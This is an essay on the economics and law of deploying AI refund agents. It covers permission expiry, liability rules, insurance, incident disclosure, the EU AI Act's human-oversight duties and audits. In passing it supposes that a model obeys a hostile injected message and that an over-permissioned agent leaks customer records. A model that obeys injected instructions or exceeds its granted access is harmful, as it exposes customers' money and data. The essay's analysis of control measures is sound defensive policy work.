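The cheapest option in the example was to launch at once and do the review during the first three months, at an expected cost to the firm of $160,000. However, the firm may never get around to the review. If the agent's permissions expire after 90 days unless the review is finished, the firm loses $325,000 in wage savings for every month the review is late, which gives it a reason to finish.

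Expiry dates on the agent's permissions don't work if someone can renew them with a click. They also don't work if the firm has already dismissed the refund team, because nobody would then dare let the permissions lapse. The firm could instead restrict the agent to refunds under $20 and keep enough people to handle the rest.

Some permissions are too dangerous to grant even for 90 days. Nagaraj and Lee show in their model that detection and reversal can't replace prevention when an action is irreversible, assuming no review can intercept it in time. The refund agent could therefore pay small refunds from the first day, but it shouldn't have permission to export customer records until the review is complete.

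### Someone who can delay the launch

A firm can give a security or risk officer the power to postpone a launch, so that the person who benefits from the saving doesn't control the decision. The officer needs a separate budget and a boss outside the project to avoid the problem with Phoenix, whose executives had authority over the people who reviewed it.

Like the security team, such an officer may ask for too much. Each extra month of delay has to prevent at least $325,000 of expected loss to be worthwhile for the firm. One compromise is to let the officer delay a launch for up to 35 working days. After that, the chief executive can go ahead but has to sign a list of the remaining weaknesses. Signing costs nothing and may make the chief executive consider those weaknesses more carefully, especially if a court might read the list later.

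An officer who serves only the firm's interest would still let the hypothetical firm skip a three-month review, so someone outside the firm has to make it take its customers' losses into account.

### Whom the current rules cover

Three recent sets of rules come up often in this debate, and they cover different companies:

| Rule | Whom it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products, including software, and some others in the supply chain | Products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026 |
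| EU AI Act, oversight duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |
| White House accord | Six AI companies that signed it | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary |

A shop that buys a refund agent from a supplier may fall outside all three.

### Liability for the harm an agent does

The EU directive on liability for defective products, in the text published by the Council of the EU, makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A security weakness can make a product defective, and the manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because an attacker exploited the weakness.

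A company can count as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on a product or develops one for its own use, so a shop that builds its own refund agent would seem to qualify. A shop that buys an agent and only sets its permissions probably would not, but it could be hard to distinguish configuring an agent from developing one.

The larger limit is that the directive compensates people only for death, injury, damaged property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. It does not compensate companies, and purely financial losses and privacy breaches do not trigger liability on their own. The most likely results of an attack on a refund agent are stolen money and a leaked customer list, and the directive does not cover most of that harm.

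If the directive covered a tenth of the $4 million that outsiders would lose in the example, and the firm counted as the manufacturer, the firm's share of the loss would rise from 60% to 64%, far short of 90%. The directive also leaves customers free to claim under data protection law, though the 60% may already include those payments.

Contracts can shift financial losses further from the company that could prevent them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive forbids contracts that limit a manufacturer's liability toward an injured person, but that ban doesn't help a client who has only lost money.

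The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

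Kokalari's reply is weak here because a duty to supervise an AI system does not by itself compensate anyone the system harms. But new liability rules would have to settle which company in the supply chain should pay, a hard question that Jahangir discusses with supporters of such rules in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). If the model obeyed a hostile message, the agent's supplier left out a filter, and the shop gave the agent an administrator's key, each contributed to the loss, but the shop could have limited it at the lowest cost. A rule that made only the model's developer pay would give the shop no reason to limit the key's permissions.

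### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its agent does however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The table gives the firm's expected cost over three years under each rule, including the cost of the review, if courts treat the review as the required level of care:

| | Skip the review | Do the review |
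|---|---|---|
| Firm bears 60% of losses | $1,080,000 | $1,435,000 |
| Strict liability for all losses | $1,800,000 | $1,675,000 |
| Negligence | $1,800,000 | $1,435,000 |

Both rules make the review worthwhile, but the margin is wider under negligence ($365,000 versus $125,000) because the review also frees the firm from paying for customers' losses.

That advantage depends on judges knowing what adequate care is. If a court accepted a one-day checklist as adequate, the firm would complete it and skip the review. A customer would also have to show what the firm failed to do, and often the firm controls the relevant logs or never kept them. Strict liability removes the question of whether the firm took adequate care and leaves the firm to find the cheapest precautions.

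Strict liability also affects how many agents a firm deploys. Under negligence, customers still bear $240,000 of expected losses after the review, so the firm ignores those losses when it decides whether to launch another agent. Strict liability makes the firm count them, but a careful firm then has to pay for harm it could not reasonably have prevented, and may give up agents that would have been useful.

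Neither rule works well on a firm that can't pay. If a firm would go bankrupt after losing $3 million, the review saves it at most $360,000, whatever a court says it owes.

### Insurance

Insurance can pay victims when the firm can't, but it may also weaken the firm's reason to be careful. If an insurer covers the firm's whole loss for the same premium with or without a review, the review saves the firm nothing.

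Suppose instead that the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. To cover the firm's own share, it would charge $360,000 a year without a review and $120,000 with one. Over three years the difference is $720,000, the same as for an uninsured firm, so the firm still skips the review. If the firm were also liable for its customers' losses, the premiums would be $600,000 and $200,000 a year. The three-year difference would then be $1.2 million, and the firm would do the review. These premiums are illustrative, not insurers' actual prices.

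On these numbers, insurance passes on the incentive that liability creates but doesn't add to it. An insurer can add to it by refusing to cover any firm that has not done a review. The insurer would have to check that the review was done, and a questionnaire would not be enough if firms are as overconfident about their agents' access as respondents in the survey for Cequence appeared to be.

An insurer can also exclude losses caused by AI. The firm then bears those losses itself, so if it knows about the exclusion, it has more reason to be careful than under a flat premium. Its customers may be worse off, because no insurer would pay them if the firm went bankrupt.

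Insurers have reason to be wary when many clients' agents share a model. An insurer with 1,000 clients that each have a 2% chance of a breach in a given year expects about 20 claims that year. If most of those clients use agents built on one model, a single flaw could bring hundreds of claims in a week. The insurer can't remove this risk by signing up more clients who use the same model.

Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear rare, large losses, so that careful firms don't lose business to reckless ones. They also expect some companies to sell an agent's work with a promise to pay if it goes wrong. A supplier that had to honor such a promise might well refuse to run a refund agent with an administrator's key. The spread of such promises is a prediction, though, and a supplier could fill its promise with exceptions.

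### Disclosure of incidents

A firm that must publicly report its agents' incidents may lose customers, which raises its own share of the loss. In the example, publicity would have to add about $3 million to the cost of a breach before the review paid for itself. That is a lot for a refund department but possibly not for a well-known brand.

Reporting costs much less than a three-month delay, and it would help other firms replace guesses such as the 6% and 2% in the example with real rates. But a firm can't report a breach it never noticed. If only half of all breaches become known, the publicity has to cost $6 million each time, which gives the firm a new reason not to look for breaches. Lower penalties for firms that report promptly would reduce this problem.

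The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. Those reports may help regulators, but unless someone publishes them, customers won't learn which firms were careless.

### Required human oversight

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current wording. Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

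The Act sets no general number of reviewers and leaves deployers free to organize their own staff. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, with some exceptions. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, since that category mainly covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Even if it were, the hypothetical firm could argue that its ten reviewers satisfied the law.

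A stricter law requiring a person to approve every case could easily produce reviewers in name only. The firm would lose money on the agent if it hired enough people to review cases properly, and its ten reviewers could spend only 25 seconds on each case. In Michigan, employees also reviewed many of the false fraud findings and failed to catch the errors.

A better rule might specify how many errors reviewers have to catch. An inspector could plant 100 false refunds among the real ones and count how many the reviewers stop. The firm could choose whether to meet the rule by adding reviewers, using better tools or giving the agent fewer cases. Reviewers might learn to recognize the planted cases, so the inspector would have to keep changing them.

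The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A firm that expects compliance to be expensive therefore has a reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028. It may also avoid redesigning an old agent, even to make it safer. This is an inference from the wording, since firms' responses can't yet be observed.

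The postponement came partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Firms that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. A clear standard could also shorten a review, because the team would spend less time deciding what to check.

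### Outside audits and certificates

The White House accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers the most advanced AI systems and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

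An ordinary firm that deploys agents hasn't signed anything, and an audit of an AI developer won't reveal that a shop gave its refund agent the wrong key. The audits could still help the shop a little if they made suppliers easier to check. But even removing the entire 15-day supplier check from the three-month review would only lower the cost of delay to $750,000, and the review would still cost more than it saves. A team that runs its checks in parallel would save no time.

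Auditing the deployers themselves is more promising. When US auditors tested their clients' IT controls more carefully, the clients had fewer breaches. Audits also make penalties more effective by raising the chance of catching a firm that skips its review. In the example, raising that chance from one in ten to one in two lowers the penalty needed to close the gap from about $3.55 million to $710,000. The usual weakness is that the firm chooses and pays the auditor, who may not want to lose a client.

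Payment companies and other platforms could require a certificate before admitting an agent. Zhang and Xu propose that platforms should have to accept any agent that meets set standards but remain free to refuse others. Under these standards, the user must have authorized the agent, be able to revoke its access, and give it no more rights than the user has. Others must be able to audit what the agent did.

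If the payment system refused uncertified agents, the hypothetical firm would not save wages by skipping the checks that the certificate required. This rule would work without anyone having to put a price on a breach. But Zhang and Xu's results come from a model and illustrative simulations. A real certificate could become a formality, or a large platform could use it to keep out its competitors' agents.

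### Small firms and the cost of waiting

A uniform rule would burden small firms most, because much of the work in a review is the same for ten employees as for 100. Suppose a firm is a tenth the size of the one in the example, with a tenth of the saving and a tenth of the possible loss, but the review work still costs $100,000. A law requiring the review would then do more harm than good, because the review would cost $197,500 in total and prevent $120,000 of losses to the firm and others combined.

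However, it makes more sense to exempt agents that can do little harm than firms with few employees. If the same small firm held enough customer data to cause a $10 million breach, the review would prevent $1.2 million of losses. The firm might still skip the review, because it would go bankrupt long before it finished paying for the damage.

The AI Act lets small and medium-sized firms use simpler technical documentation, and the 2026 changes extended this to somewhat larger firms. The changes also softened a duty that applies well beyond high-risk systems. Suppliers and deployers previously had to ensure their staff's understanding of AI, and now they have to support it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the Act still asks too much of high-risk systems. The complaint is partly justified when the standards firms would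 use to comply are missing.

Delay can also hurt the people a review is supposed to protect. If the old refund team let through 200 harmful errors a day and the agent with its reviewers lets through 89, then waiting 65 working days means about 7,200 more errors. At $400 each, those errors cost $2.9 million, more than twice the losses the review prevents. At $20 each, the total is $144,000, and the review is still worth doing if the firm can finish it in 35 working days.

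Delaying the launch loses the firm $975,000 in savings, but the team receives three more months of wages. If its members would otherwise have been out of work, society loses much less than the firm does. A regulator who counted only the firm's costs would therefore allow too many launches without a review. Ignoring the old team's errors would lead a regulator to require too many delays.
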